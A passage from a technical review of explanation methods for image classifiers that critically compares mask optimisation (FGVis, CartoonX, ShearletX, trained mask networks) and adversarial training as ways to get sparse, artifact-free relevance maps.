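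The choice of black may explain the result. Masking a black background pixel doesn't change the image, so it doesn't affect the class score. When all values start at 1, the sorting step breaks ties arbitrarily and the area penalty leaves the highest-ranked pixels at 1, so any background pixels among them can stay there. SSplain's pull towards zero would remove these pixels. This is an advantage on these images, but it doesn't come from smoothness. A photograph without a black background would not have this problem.

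The main comparison also ran extremal perturbations with an unfavourable setting. Sunger and colleagues report a "smoothing factor" of 0.05, which appears to be an option in Facebook's code that blurs the finished mask and is off by default. At 0.05, the blur has a standard deviation of about 11 pixels, enough to spread the relevance of a thin vessel well into the background. The method already smooths masks during the optimisation, using max-convolution, although Sunger and colleagues criticise it for smoothing them only afterwards.

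SSplain's starting point may matter as much as its constraints. The initial mask is the image itself, scaled so that its brightest pixel is 1, so it already follows the shape of the vessels and is zero elsewhere. Starting from ones on all vessel pixels gave worse results on every metric, even with 400 iterations instead of 50. If each iteration takes one Adam step at the stated learning rate of 0.01, a mask value can move by only about 0.5 in 50 iterations, so the final ranking may still partly reflect brightness. The nine baselines don't include ranking the pixels by brightness alone, without the classifier, which would be a useful comparison. In one example, the map changed when Sunger and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights, so it isn't just a copy of the image.

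The sparsity result is also weaker than the name SSplain (Sparse and Smooth Explainer) suggests. When Sunger and colleagues lowered the limit from half of the vessel pixels to 25%, 12.5% or 10%, the results for both the accuracy tests and the connected segments got worse.

SSplain was also tested on 500 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). It did best on every test for the digits. For the clothes, it had the best insertion accuracy, but occlusion and input times gradient did better on deletion. The weaker deletion result is unsurprising, because SSplain optimises only preservation.

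The roughness weight for these tests was 0.001 for the digits and 0.0001 for the clothes, compared with 0.00001 for the eye images. SSplain replaces the weight on mask size with a limit that a user can understand, but it still needs a roughness weight, which varied by a factor of 100 across the three data sets.

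## Avoiding artifacts without a smooth pixel mask

A smooth mask prevents artifacts because it can't contain fine patterns, but this also keeps it from isolating fine details that support the model's prediction. Researchers have therefore tried other ways to prevent artifacts. Some block the optimisation steps that create new features, some mask the components of an image instead of its pixels, and some train a network to produce good masks for many images.

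### Filtering the gradient

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler et al., 2019) introduced FGVis, which has no roughness penalty and gives every pixel three mask values, one per colour channel. To avoid artifacts, FGVis limits the activity of the classifier's neurons, each of which responds to a certain feature at a certain place in the image. No neuron should be more active on the masked image than on the original. In a clear sky, for example, the neurons that detect edges are inactive, so a mask that draws stripes there would break this rule by activating them.

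At each optimisation step, the program works backwards from the class score through the neurons to find out how each mask value should change. FGVis filters the gradient at every neuron:

g′ = g · [h(e) ≤ max(0, h(x))] · [h(e) ≥ min(0, h(x))]

Here g is the gradient that reaches the neuron, and h(x) and h(e) are the neuron's activations on the original and the masked image. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. For example, if the activation is 2.0 on the original image and 1.5 on the masked image, the gradient passes, and the program can change the mask to raise or lower the masked image's activation. If the activation on the masked image is 2.1 instead, the gradient becomes 0, and the neuron no longer influences the mask.

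Wagner and colleagues did not cut off the excess activation itself, because that would have changed the classifier they want to explain. The filter therefore doesn't guarantee that activations stay within their limits. An activation of 2.1 still contributes to the class score, and it can rise further when the program changes the mask because of other neurons. The filter also lets activations fall, so it only partly prevents a mask from creating a pattern by removing part of the image, such as turning an 8 into a 3 by erasing its left strokes.

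### The limousine and the agama

To test the filter, Wagner and colleagues asked for explanations of classes that were not in the image. They started with an empty mask, which gives a uniformly grey image, and adjusted it to maximise the probability of the absent class. They left out the size penalty to make artifacts easier to produce. If the filter works, the mask should stay empty.

In one example, Wagner and colleagues used a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, and the target class "limousine", which is absent from the photograph. Without the filter, the optimiser produced an image made mostly of artificial structures, which VGG16 classified as a limousine with a probability of 1. With the filter, the image stayed grey. When they changed the target class to "agama", the filtered version showed a recognisable lizard, while the unfiltered version marked far fewer pixels. They assume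 that the unfiltered mask had added structures that were not in the photograph. If so, artifacts can make a mask seem better, because smaller masks are usually judged to be better.

They repeated the test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the class that the network considered least likely. Without the filter, the optimiser succeeded on every image for all four networks, but with it, the optimiser succeeded on 0.2% of images for VGG16 and none for AlexNet, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. They also tested 998 classes on a single black image, on which a mask can draw by replacing pixels with grey. The optimiser again succeeded for every class without the filter, and for at most 0.1% of classes with it.

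These results show that the filter prevents the optimiser from creating evidence for a class that is absent from the image. They don't show whether it also prevents the optimiser from exaggerating weak evidence that is present, or whether the mask marks the right pixels.

### Whether FGVis marks the right pixels

Colour provides a partial check on the FGVis masks. For VGG16, the masks keep the yellow of school buses but mainly the edges of minivans. Wagner and colleagues swapped the colour channels of the unmasked photographs. On average, 83.3% of the 21 minivans kept their label, compared with 8.3% of the 42 school buses. The samples are small, but the difference is large and consistent with the masks.

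Small eye lesions are another good test, because a smooth mask would probably blur them. Wagner and colleagues used their method, FGVis, to explain a classifier for diabetic eye disease, and compared the marked regions with experts' annotations on 89 retinal images. With a required overlap of 50%, FGVis detected small red dots in 86.0% of the images that contained them, compared with 50% for an earlier method based on coarse activation maps. The coarse method did better on haemorrhages, detecting them in 97.2% of images compared with 90.5% for FGVis. This would be expected if fine masks help mainly with tiny evidence. However, the annotations show where doctors see lesions, which may not be exactly what the classifier uses.

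FGVis also had the lowest deletion score on ImageNet, 0.064 for ResNet50 compared with 0.108 for RISE, the next best method. This is weaker evidence because FGVis optimised its masks for deletion with a grey replacement, and the test uses the same replacement. I-GOS also got lower deletion scores without its roughness penalty, so a low score doesn't rule out artifacts.

Fine masks can also contain patterns that are hard to interpret. The FGVis masks for ResNet50 show a grid that continues faintly outside the object, and those for VGG16 often mark pixels at the edge of the image. These patterns may come from the structure of the networks.

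A related method also compares the classifier's activations on the original and the masked image. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) uses a small network to produce a yes-or-no mask and penalises the difference

Σ α_l · d(φ_l(x), φ_l(e))

where φ_l are the activations in layer l, d is a distance and α_l is the layer's weight. Unlike the FGVis filter, this penalises activations for falling as well as rising. Hiding an irrelevant dog reduces the activations that respond to the dog, so the penalty works against a small mask unless the layer weights prevent this. The method also brings back a smoothness penalty, along with several other weighted terms.

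### Wavelets and CartoonX

Another way to prevent artifacts is to describe the image differently before masking it. Wavelets describe an image as a coarse version of itself plus details of different sizes. For example, a row of four pixels might have the values 8, 6, 3 and 3. The averages of the two pairs are 7 and 3, and the pixels differ from these averages by 1 and 0. The average of 7 and 3 is 5, and both differ from it by 2. The four numbers 5, 2, 1 and 0 describe the row completely. Apart from scaling, they are its coefficients for the Haar wavelet, the simplest kind.

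If a mask sets the third coefficient to 0, the row becomes 7, 7, 3, 3. The small difference between the first two pixels is gone, but the larger step in the middle remains. A uniform row of 8, 8, 8, 8 has coefficients 8, 0, 0 and 0. A pixel mask with a black replacement can turn this row into the stripes 8, 0, 8, 0, but a mask on the coefficients can't, because multiplying a detail coefficient of 0 by any mask value still gives 0.

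Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, used this idea for a method called CartoonX. It applies the rate-distortion approach of Macdonald and colleagues to wavelet coefficients:

minimise E[d(f(x), f(W⁻¹(m·h + (1 − m)·v)))] + λ·‖m‖₁

Here h are the image's wavelet coefficients, m is the mask on them, and W⁻¹ turns coefficients back into an image. The noise v has the mean and spread of the image's own coefficients at the same scale, and d measures how much the classifier's output changes. There is no roughness penalty. The size penalty already favours images made of smooth areas with sharp borders, because they need few wavelet coefficients.

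The result is a simplified greyscale picture that readers have to interpret differently from a pixel mask. A few coefficients can fill a large area with blur, while sharp detail takes many. Sharp detail that remains is therefore probably relevant, but a blurred area may remain only because it takes so few coefficients. In a photograph classified as "sports car", CartoonX blurs another car and some dogs, which suggests that their details don't matter to the classification.

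CartoonX can still produce a misleading picture. MobileNetV3-Small classified a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX picture the man seems to be holding a baby. Kolek and colleagues suggest that the network associates the man's pose with babies, and babies with diapers. But the mask may have made the dog look like a baby by removing the details that identify it as a dog. Their explanation has some support because the network classified the original photograph as "diaper", but the picture alone isn't enough to choose between the two explanations.

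### From CartoonX to ShearletX

ShearletX, which Kolek and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the method that separated the harp from the child. It changes CartoonX in two ways. First, it penalises the brightness that remains in the picture, which removes most of the irrelevant blur. Adding only this penalty to CartoonX gives WaveletX.

Second, ShearletX replaces wavelets with shearlets, which suit edges better. *On the sample complexity of Fourier compressed sensing* (2026) describes shearlets as functions that point in different directions and become more elongated as they get finer. A shearlet of width a is about √a long, so one that is 1/256 of the image wide is about 1/16 of the image long. About 16 of these cover a straight edge across the image, compared with 256 wavelets of the same width, which are as long as they are wide.

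The ShearletX objective is

maximise E[f_c(S⁻¹(m·S(x) + (1 − m)·u))] − λ₁·‖m‖₁ − λ₂·‖S⁻¹(m·S(x))‖₁

where S computes the shearlet coefficients, S⁻¹ turns them back into an image, and u is noise. The λ₁ term favours few shearlets, and the λ₂ term favours a picture that is mostly black. Kolek and colleagues set the weights to 1 and 2, but say that many other combinations work if one wants a sparser or fuller picture. ShearletX therefore avoids the roughness weight but not the choice of weights as such.

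### Why masking shearlets creates no new edges

In a continuous image, which has detail at every scale down to zero, one can recognise edges from the finest shearlets. Where there is no edge, the coefficients shrink faster than any power of a as the width a approaches zero. At an edge, the coefficients of shearlets that line up with it shrink more slowly. A mask multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, so

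|m · S(x)| ≤ |S(x)|

and the masked coefficients shrink at least as fast as before. Creating an edge would require larger coefficients at the finest scales, which such a mask can't produce. A pixel mask has no such limit, since a jump in the mask creates an edge wherever the image differs from the replacement.

The printed proof has a gap because it assumes that the masked coefficients are the shearlet coefficients of the masked image. Shearlets overlap so much that most sets of coefficients don't belong to any image, so turning the masked coefficients into an image and computing its shearlet coefficients generally gives different numbers. The conclusion may still hold, but it needs a further argument.

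Kolek and colleagues prove a similar theorem for WaveletX, where this step is valid because the wavelets don't duplicate one another's information. The theorem also needs the wavelets to be smooth, but their formal statement leaves this out. It allows any nonredundant wavelets that each cover a limited area, including the Haar wavelet, for which the theorem is false. A Haar wavelet has a sharp jump, so a mask that keeps only one of them can put an edge into a perfectly smooth image.

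Even a correct theorem would not rule out new edges in digital images. It describes what happens as the width of the shearlets approaches zero, but the finest shearlets in a digital image are a few pixels wide. The theorem doesn't limit how steeply the brightness can change across two or three pixels, and people would see a steep change as an edge. For example, the Haar coefficients of the row 1, 2, 3, 4 are 2.5, −1, −0.5 and −0.5. Removing the last two gives 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, which doubles the step in the middle. Researchers therefore have to count the new edges in real masked images.

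### The comparison on 500 photographs

Kolek and colleagues did this on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18 classifier. They compared ShearletX and WaveletX with the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues, which were set to cover 20% of the image, and with pixel masks without smoothness constraints. The running times in the table are for a different classifier, MobileNetV3-Small.

| Method | New edges | Conciseness-preciseness score | Seconds per image |
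|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth pixel mask | almost none | below ShearletX on all versions | 11.6 |
| Unconstrained pixel mask | very many | best on the entropy version | not reported |
| WaveletX | few | below ShearletX on all versions | 8.0 |
| ShearletX | few | above smooth masks and WaveletX on all versions | 54.3 |

The smooth masks keep more irrelevant content. The unconstrained masks have a high entropy-based score but are unsuitable because they add new edges. ShearletX adds somewhat more edges than smooth masks on average, but even its worst cases add far fewer than the worst unconstrained masks.

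ShearletX's advantage over smooth masks on the conciseness-preciseness score results partly from how the masks are optimised. ShearletX optimises for a high class probability and low remaining brightness, both of which raise one version of the score, while smooth masks must fill their target area even when a smaller area would be enough. But the advantage also held for smaller target areas, and the harp and throne examples directly show the supporting pixels separated from the rest.

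ShearletX is nearly five times slower than smooth masks because it has so many values to optimise. For a 256×256 image, the shearlet mask has 49 values for each of the 65,536 pixels, about 3.2 million in total.

It can also change colours. In the Haar example, removing the first coefficient turns 8, 6, 3, 3 into 3, 1, −2, −2, which keeps the differences between pixels but changes their brightness. Kolek and colleagues say that ShearletX keeps a colour when the classification depends on it, as with the green of a frog, and may distort it otherwise. A false colour is content that the photograph didn't have, but the hallucination score doesn't measure it because the score only counts edges.

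Finally, ShearletX doesn't rank the pixels. Several shearlets overlap at each pixel, and most shearlets have mask values close to 0 or 1. When Kolek and colleagues restored shearlets in order of their mask values, the class probability rose quickly and then collapsed, because the remaining shearlets were restored in an arbitrary order. Ranking pixels by their brightness in the ShearletX picture worked better. With lower penalty weights, this ranking had the best insertion curves on two of three classifiers, but not the best deletion curves.

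### Later work with wavelets

*One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) also starts with all wavelet coefficients and removes as many as it can while preserving the class score. It reports which scales matter as well as which locations, so unlike a pixel mask over a dog's fur, it can show whether a classifier relies on fine texture or larger shapes.

CartoonX explains a classifier that has already been trained, whereas *RW-Net* (2025) builds on CartoonX's objective while training a classifier from scratch to classify three-dimensional point clouds from few examples. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* uses Haar wavelets to estimate the effects of its 256 patches. It needs 1,023 randomly masked images and the original, but no gradients. The sparse estimate often gives many patches the same value, usually zero, which prevents a complete ranking. The method therefore combines two estimates and smooths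 one of them with a Gaussian blur half a patch wide. This solves the ranking problem but doesn't recover fine detail, because each patch of a very large image covers many pixels.

### Networks that learn to produce masks

A trained mask network is less likely to create artifacts because it has to use the same weights for every image. In the earlier faint-pattern example, the mask had to darken one particular half of the 50,176 pixels, and which half depended on how the classifier reacted to each pixel of that image. An optimiser working on a single image gets this information from the gradient at every step. A trained network receives only the image and the class, so learning to produce such patterns is much harder than learning that the evidence for cats is usually on cats.

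Dabkowski and Gal concede that a network could in theory still learn to produce artifacts, but say this is hard in practice. They trained each network on 250,000 images and chose a new replacement every time. Half the time the replacement was a blurred copy of the image, and otherwise it was a random colour with noise, so a pattern tuned to one replacement would often fail.

Dabkowski and Gal still encourage smoothness, as do Stalder and colleagues. Both train with a roughness penalty, and Dabkowski and Gal also enlarge a coarser mask to four times its width and height. Neither paper tests a network trained without the penalty, so it isn't clear how much of the protection against artifacts comes from learning over many images.

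Dabkowski and Gal tested their masks for GoogLeNet on localisation and on their crop score. Lower is better for both.

| Source of the box | Localisation error | Crop score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-drawn boxes | 0% | 0.284 |
| Trained mask network | 36.9% | 0.318 |
| Excitation backprop | 39.0% | 0.415 |
| Plain gradient | 41.7% | 0.451 |
| Central box, half the image | 46.3% | 0.645 |
| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.366 |

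For comparison, a method trained on hand-drawn boxes had a localisation error of 34.3%. The crop score is more relevant because it depends on the classifier's output. The network's score is close to that of the hand-drawn boxes. This suggests that its crops contain enough evidence, but not that the masks mark the right pixels within them.

Stalder and colleagues compared masks with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Accuracy is the percentage of the image where the mask agrees with the outline, and overlap is the area inside both divided by the area inside either. "Dabkowski and Gal's loss" is a version that Stalder and colleagues trained with their own network design.

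| Mask | Accuracy, VOC, VGG-16 | Overlap, VOC, VGG-16 | Accuracy, COCO, ResNet-50 | Overlap, COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 66.3 | 0 | 70.4 | 0 |
| Whole image | 33.7 | 33.7 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Extremal perturbations | 63.9 | 35.0 | 56.9 | 29.8 |
| iGOS++ | 70.2 | 24.1 | 69.6 | 21.6 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's loss | 59.6 | 39.9 | 41.4 | 30.8 |
| Stalder and colleagues | 74.6 | 38.0 | 65.3 | 27.4 |

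On VOC, their network does well on both measures. On COCO with ResNet-50, an empty mask has higher accuracy than the network's masks, and a mask covering the whole image has higher overlap. Stalder and colleagues say this combination was the hardest to train for. They also note that a mask may be right to cover only a face when the outline covers the whole body, so a poor score here doesn't necessarily mean a poor explanation.

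Stalder and colleagues' masks depend strongly on the class. In photographs of cats, VGG-16 gave "cat" an average probability of 73%. This fell to 61% with the cat mask and to 6% with the dog mask. When they used Dabkowski and Gal's loss in their own version of the network, not the original, the probability was still 59% with the dog mask, so that mask must have kept much of the cat.

The trained network's clearest advantage is speed. It took 8 seconds to explain VGG-16 on 210 VOC images, while extremal perturbations took almost six hours, or about 102 seconds per image. Training took up to 12 hours, so the network saves time once a researcher has more than about 420 images to explain.

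### Whether a trained network explains the classifier

A mask network could do well on these tests by learning to outline objects. Suppose a classifier recognises polar bears by the snow. If the network marks the bear, its mask looks convincing and gets a high localisation score, but it hides the problem the user needs to find. The training objective discourages this, because a mask that shows only the bear would not preserve the classifier's score. But the network learns what works across many images, so if a classifier usually recognises cats by their ears but one particular cat by its collar, the network will probably still mark the ears.

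Dabkowski and Gal criticise masks optimised for one image because they fit that image rather than the classifier's general behaviour. The criticism is fair when the mask fits an artifact, but someone asking why the classifier made its decision on one image wants a mask that fits that image.

Stalder and colleagues found a few images in which their network gave its strongest mask to a class that the classifier did not rank first. They suggest that the network may have learned to detect those objects better than the classifier. They trained it with the correct labels rather than the classifier's predictions, which may encourage this. When the network finds an object that the classifier missed, its mask no longer explains the classifier.

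Other examples suggest that trained networks do learn something about the classifier. One of Stalder and colleagues' masks marks a region as a bottle in an image that has none, and the classifier also gives "bottle" a probability of over 60%. Their masks for trains include the tracks, as do those of the other methods. Dabkowski and Gal's network produces larger masks for AlexNet than for GoogLeNet or ResNet-50, possibly because AlexNet is weaker and needs more evidence.

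Once trained, these networks produce masks without running the classifier, so randomising the classifier's weights doesn't change the masks. To apply the weight-randomisation test, a researcher would have to train a new mask network for the randomised classifier and compare the results. Sarpong and Commey note more generally that a mask network is an additional model whose own validity needs checking. Another check, suggested by the snow example, is to train a classifier to rely on a known shortcut and see whether the mask network marks it.

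*P-TAME* (2025) takes features from a second, frozen image classifier and trains only a small component that combines them into a map for each class. The method therefore doesn't depend on the design of the classifier it explains, but it can only use features that the second classifier detects.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains its network to rank pixels by importance. It uses DINOv3, a large pre-trained vision model, as a frozen encoder and trains only the decoder and the class representation. It also refines the network at test time for images unlike the training data, where general patterns are least likely to apply. Both methods start from features that another model learned, so the concern about outlining objects remains.

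*Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) trains a small network from scratch for every mask. Each mask can therefore fit the individual decision, but the method loses the speed and the protection against artifacts that come from learning over many images. To find several explanations for the same decision, the method adds up the masks already found, caps the values at 1, and penalises the next mask for overlapping the result. This could reveal a second sufficient region that a single mask would miss.

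## Training the classifier to give sparser and steadier relevance maps

A relevance map depends on the classifier as well as on the method that computes it. Some researchers therefore keep the plain gradient map and change how they train the classifier.

### Why gradient maps look noisy

Gradient maps of ordinary classifiers tend to be speckled, as *SmoothGrad* (2017) illustrates with a map for the class "gazelle". *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three hypotheses. The speckle may be accurate, because the classifier responds to scattered pixels. It may be meaningless local variation, because the gradient of a ReLU network can change abruptly between nearby inputs. Or important features may have small gradients because the score is already close to its maximum, although this better explains why important pixels are missing from a map than why the map is speckled.

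When the input to a ReLU unit rises from −0.01 to 0.01, its gradient jumps from 0 to 1, but its output rises by only 0.01. A large network has many ReLU units, so a tiny change to an image can switch some of them on or off and alter the relevance map while hardly affecting the class score.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tested this by training networks that differed only in how much they rounded the ReLU's corner, then measuring the fine detail in each gradient map. Across three data sets, with ten training runs per setting, sharper corners gave maps with more fine detail on average, so the corners contribute to the speckle. But the experiment doesn't show that the speckle was meaningless, because a network with rounded corners is a different function and may rely less on fine detail. Mehrpanah and colleagues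 think the speckle reflects the network's reliance on such detail.

A gradient map with less speckle can still highlight the wrong part of the image. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) uses images with two blocks, only one of which contains the evidence. The gradients of ordinary classifiers also highlight the empty block, because other images in the data set have their evidence there. The paper calls this feature leakage. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) also finds feature leakage in integrated-gradient maps of adversarially trained classifiers, and reports that combining smoother activations with a curvature penalty doesn't remove it.

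### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a classifier on images that a program has altered to cause errors. It minimises

average over the training images of [max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y)]

where y is the correct label and the condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel changes by more than ε. For each image, the program searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the classifier to do better on the altered image. The original purpose was to make classifiers robust against such attacks.

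Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, show why adversarial training favours sparse maps in a one-layer classifier with weights w. The most harmful attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the correct class's score, for a total drop of ε·‖w‖₁. Suppose one classifier has weights of 0.5 on 4 pixels and another has weights of 0.05 on 400 pixels. With ε = 0.1, the attack lowers the first classifier's score by 0.2 and the second's by 2. Training against this attack therefore favours the classifier that relies on fewer pixels.

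This depends on how the attack is limited. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of δ (an l2 attack), the score falls by ε·‖w‖₂. Both classifiers have ‖w‖₂ = 1, so both lose 0.1 and the attack gives no reason to prefer the sparse one.

Chalasani and colleagues found the same effect in deeper networks. They compared adversarial training to an l1 penalty on the network's weights and measured sparsity with the Gini index of integrated-gradient maps.

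| Data | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost (points) | Gini gain, l1 weight penalty | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |

The weight penalty had much less effect, so penalising the weights of a deep network is a poor way to get sparse maps.

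Adversarial training might also protect optimised masks from artifacts. The faint pattern in the earlier 224×224 example changed no pixel by more than 0.02. A classifier trained against changes of that size should resist it, but might not resist stronger patterns, such as the outlines of the barn. Chalasani and colleagues didn't test this, because they studied relevance maps, not optimised masks.

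### The link to an l1 penalty

In October 2026, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Their training objective is

average loss + ε·V + λ·(weight decay)

where weight decay is half the sum of the squared weights. To calculate V, one takes each training image, finds how far the classifier's output can move away from the correct label when no pixel changes by more than ε, divides this by ε, and averages the results. Lunk and colleagues call V a total variation, but it compares outputs for similar images, not neighbouring values in a mask.

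For small ε, the output is nearly linear around each image, so V approaches the average l1 norm of the gradient. If the gradient at a three-pixel image is (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and ε is 0.01, the output can change by up to 0.01 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.01. Dividing by ε gives the gradient's l1 norm, 1. The objective therefore penalises the total size of the gradient map, much as mask methods penalise mask size, but training adjusts the classifier instead of the mask.

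The main theorem describes what happens as the numbers of training images and neurons grow while ε and λ shrink at suitable rates. With n images, for example, one can use n neurons and set ε and λ to n^(−1/3), so a million images give ε = 0.01. The theorem says that some sequence of ever larger trained networks then approaches a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, it has the smallest value of

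average ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α·(complexity of f)

where α is the limit of λ/ε and the complexity is the least weight decay needed to represent f.

Lunk and colleagues illustrate this choice among equally good classifiers with two-dimensional data whose labels are random in a central square, so no rule does better there than any other. Ordinary training fits the random labels with a very irregular boundary. Training against attacks that limit the change to each input separately gives boundaries mostly parallel to the axes, so the output near them depends mainly on one of the two inputs. With l2 attacks, the boundaries are roughly diagonal and the gradients aren't sparse.

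The theorem makes strong assumptions: there are only two classes, the data have a continuous density that is positive everywhere in the region studied, and weight decay remains about as strong as the adversarial term. The objective matches standard adversarial training only for particular losses, which don't include the cross-entropy loss used in the experiments. The argument that a small l1 norm gives a sparse map is also informal for nonlinear networks. As with masks, the norm falls when every value shrinks by the same factor. For this part of the argument, Lunk and colleagues rely on the linear case, where l1 penalties are known to favour sparse weights.

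### Sparsity at different perturbation sizes

To check the theory on deeper networks, Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different values of ε, five times each, and examined existing ResNet50 classifiers for ImageNet. Larger values of ε gave sparser gradients. Even small values increased sparsity, with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training. The theorem covers only vanishing perturbations, so it doesn't predict that sparsity increases with ε, but the increase is unsurprising because ε multiplies the penalty in the objective.

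One of their sparsity scores is the share of gradient values below a fixed threshold, which rises even if all the values merely shrink. Their other score, Hoyer sparsity, avoids this problem:

(√d − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂)/(√d − 1)

The sparsity score of d values is 0 when all have the same magnitude and 1 when only one is non-zero. The 8×8 mask with a 2×2 block of ones scores (8 − 4/2)/7 = 0.86. For networks with one hidden layer that distinguish frogs from ships, the gradient maps scored about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. They scored 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the objective that includes V. These are clear gains, but the maps are still far from singling out a few pixels. In the ResNet50 maps, most values were very close to 0 but very few were exactly 0, so counting non-zero pixels would show almost no gain.

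The experiments with l2 attacks support the theory, because these attacks did not noticeably increase Hoyer sparsity on CIFAR-10 and even lowered it as ε grew. However, a sparse, structured map is not evidence that the class is present. For a photograph of a hummingbird, Lunk and colleagues also computed gradient maps for "goldfish" and "tennis ball", and adversarial training made these maps sparser and more structured too.

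The theory also gives no reason to expect spatial smoothness, because the l1 norm doesn't depend on where the values are. Any grouping has to come from the images or the network's design.

### Smoothing the classifier's features

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026) adds smoothing of the classifier's internal feature maps to adversarial training. It does not smooth the relevance map or mask itself, and it mainly measures how stable relevance maps are between similar images rather than how spatially smooth each map is.

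The argument starts with a one-layer classifier f(x) = H(w·x), whose gradient is H′(w·x)·w. If x′ is a nearby image, the gradients differ by at most

(largest |H″|) · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

Here H″ is the curvature of H. For the sigmoid function it is at most about 0.096, so with ‖w‖ = 5, an image change of length 0.1 can change the gradient by at most 0.096 × 25 × 0.1 = 0.24. The paper concludes that training should keep curvature low.

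This model can't explain the instability that matters most to a reader, where relevance moves from one pixel to another. Its gradient is always a multiple of w, so a change in the image can only make the whole map stronger or weaker. The bound also fails for ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero.

The proposed block blurs each feature map from an early layer with a 3×3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the original maps. Later layers can therefore still use the original detail. The study compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with this block.

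It measures one form of stability by adding noise to the image and checking how similar the maps look. Adversarial training improves this similarity, and smoothing improves it further. The other measure, relative output stability, is the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the class scores, taken over slightly altered images that keep the same label. Lower values are better. The table shows the results for plain gradient maps.

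| Data | Training | Accuracy (%) | Gini index | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9 | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.3 | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9 | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.8 | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | Ordinary | 96.3 | 0.51 | 2.74 |
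| | Adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial with smoothing | 66.6 | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training makes the maps sparser but worsens relative output stability. Smoothing restores much of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. The ordinary classifier still has the best stability value on all three datasets.

Part of this trade-off may come from how the score is calculated. It uses relative change, so a gradient value that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one that goes from 0.5 to 1, and adversarial training leaves many values close to zero. Adversarial training also tends to make the class scores steadier, which worsens the result because the calculation divides by the change in class scores.

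The CIFAR-10 difference between 2.55 and 2.54 is too small to show a benefit. The printed formula gives the Gaussian filter a standard deviation of about 5 pixels for a 32-pixel-wide image, which makes it almost a plain average within a 3×3 window. Yet a version with a plain averaging filter scored 2.59, worse than no smoothing. Differences of this size may reflect chance variation between training runs.

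Accuracy falls sharply, especially on ImageNette, where adversarial training lowers it by 25.5 points for a Gini gain of 0.02, and smoothing lowers it by another 4.2 points. Sparser maps can come with a much smaller loss. For integrated-gradient maps on CIFAR-10, the Gini index rose by 0.10 and accuracy fell by 10.4 points in the March 2026 study, while Chalasani and colleagues reported a rise of 0.08 and a fall of 0.57 points. Their ε of 1.0 probably refers to brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, which would make their perturbations about 25 times smaller than those in the March 2026 study.

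To test faithfulness, the study removed the highest-ranked pixels, filled the gaps from neighbouring pixels, and measured the area over the perturbation curve. With smoothing, the area rose from 0.13 to 0.19 for gradient maps on ImageNette but fell from 0.31 to 0.28 for integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST. Comparisons between differently trained classifiers are hard to interpret because one classifier may be more sensitive to missing pixels than another.

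### What the 65 participants preferred

Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision took part in the user study. Each saw gradient maps for 20 images, half from Fashion-MNIST and half from CIFAR-10, with one map from each of the three classifiers. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and on whether it made them trust the classification, without knowing which classifier the map came from. At the end, they compared the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

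| Training | Sufficient information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Participants often called the ordinary maps too noisy and the adversarial maps sharp but incomplete. Most of the improvement in the ratings came from adversarial training. Smoothing added 0.34 points to the sufficiency ratings but only 0.06 to the trust ratings, where the standard deviation was about 1 for both.

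The trust ratings are also a reason for caution, because on both data sets the classifier with the most trusted maps makes about twice as many errors as the ordinary one. The study didn't ask participants to predict the classifier's behaviour or find its mistakes.

### Removing weights

Pruning removes weights from a trained network, usually to save computation. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) tested how pruning affects the relevance maps of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette. They removed the weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their initial values, retrained the network, and repeated the cycle.

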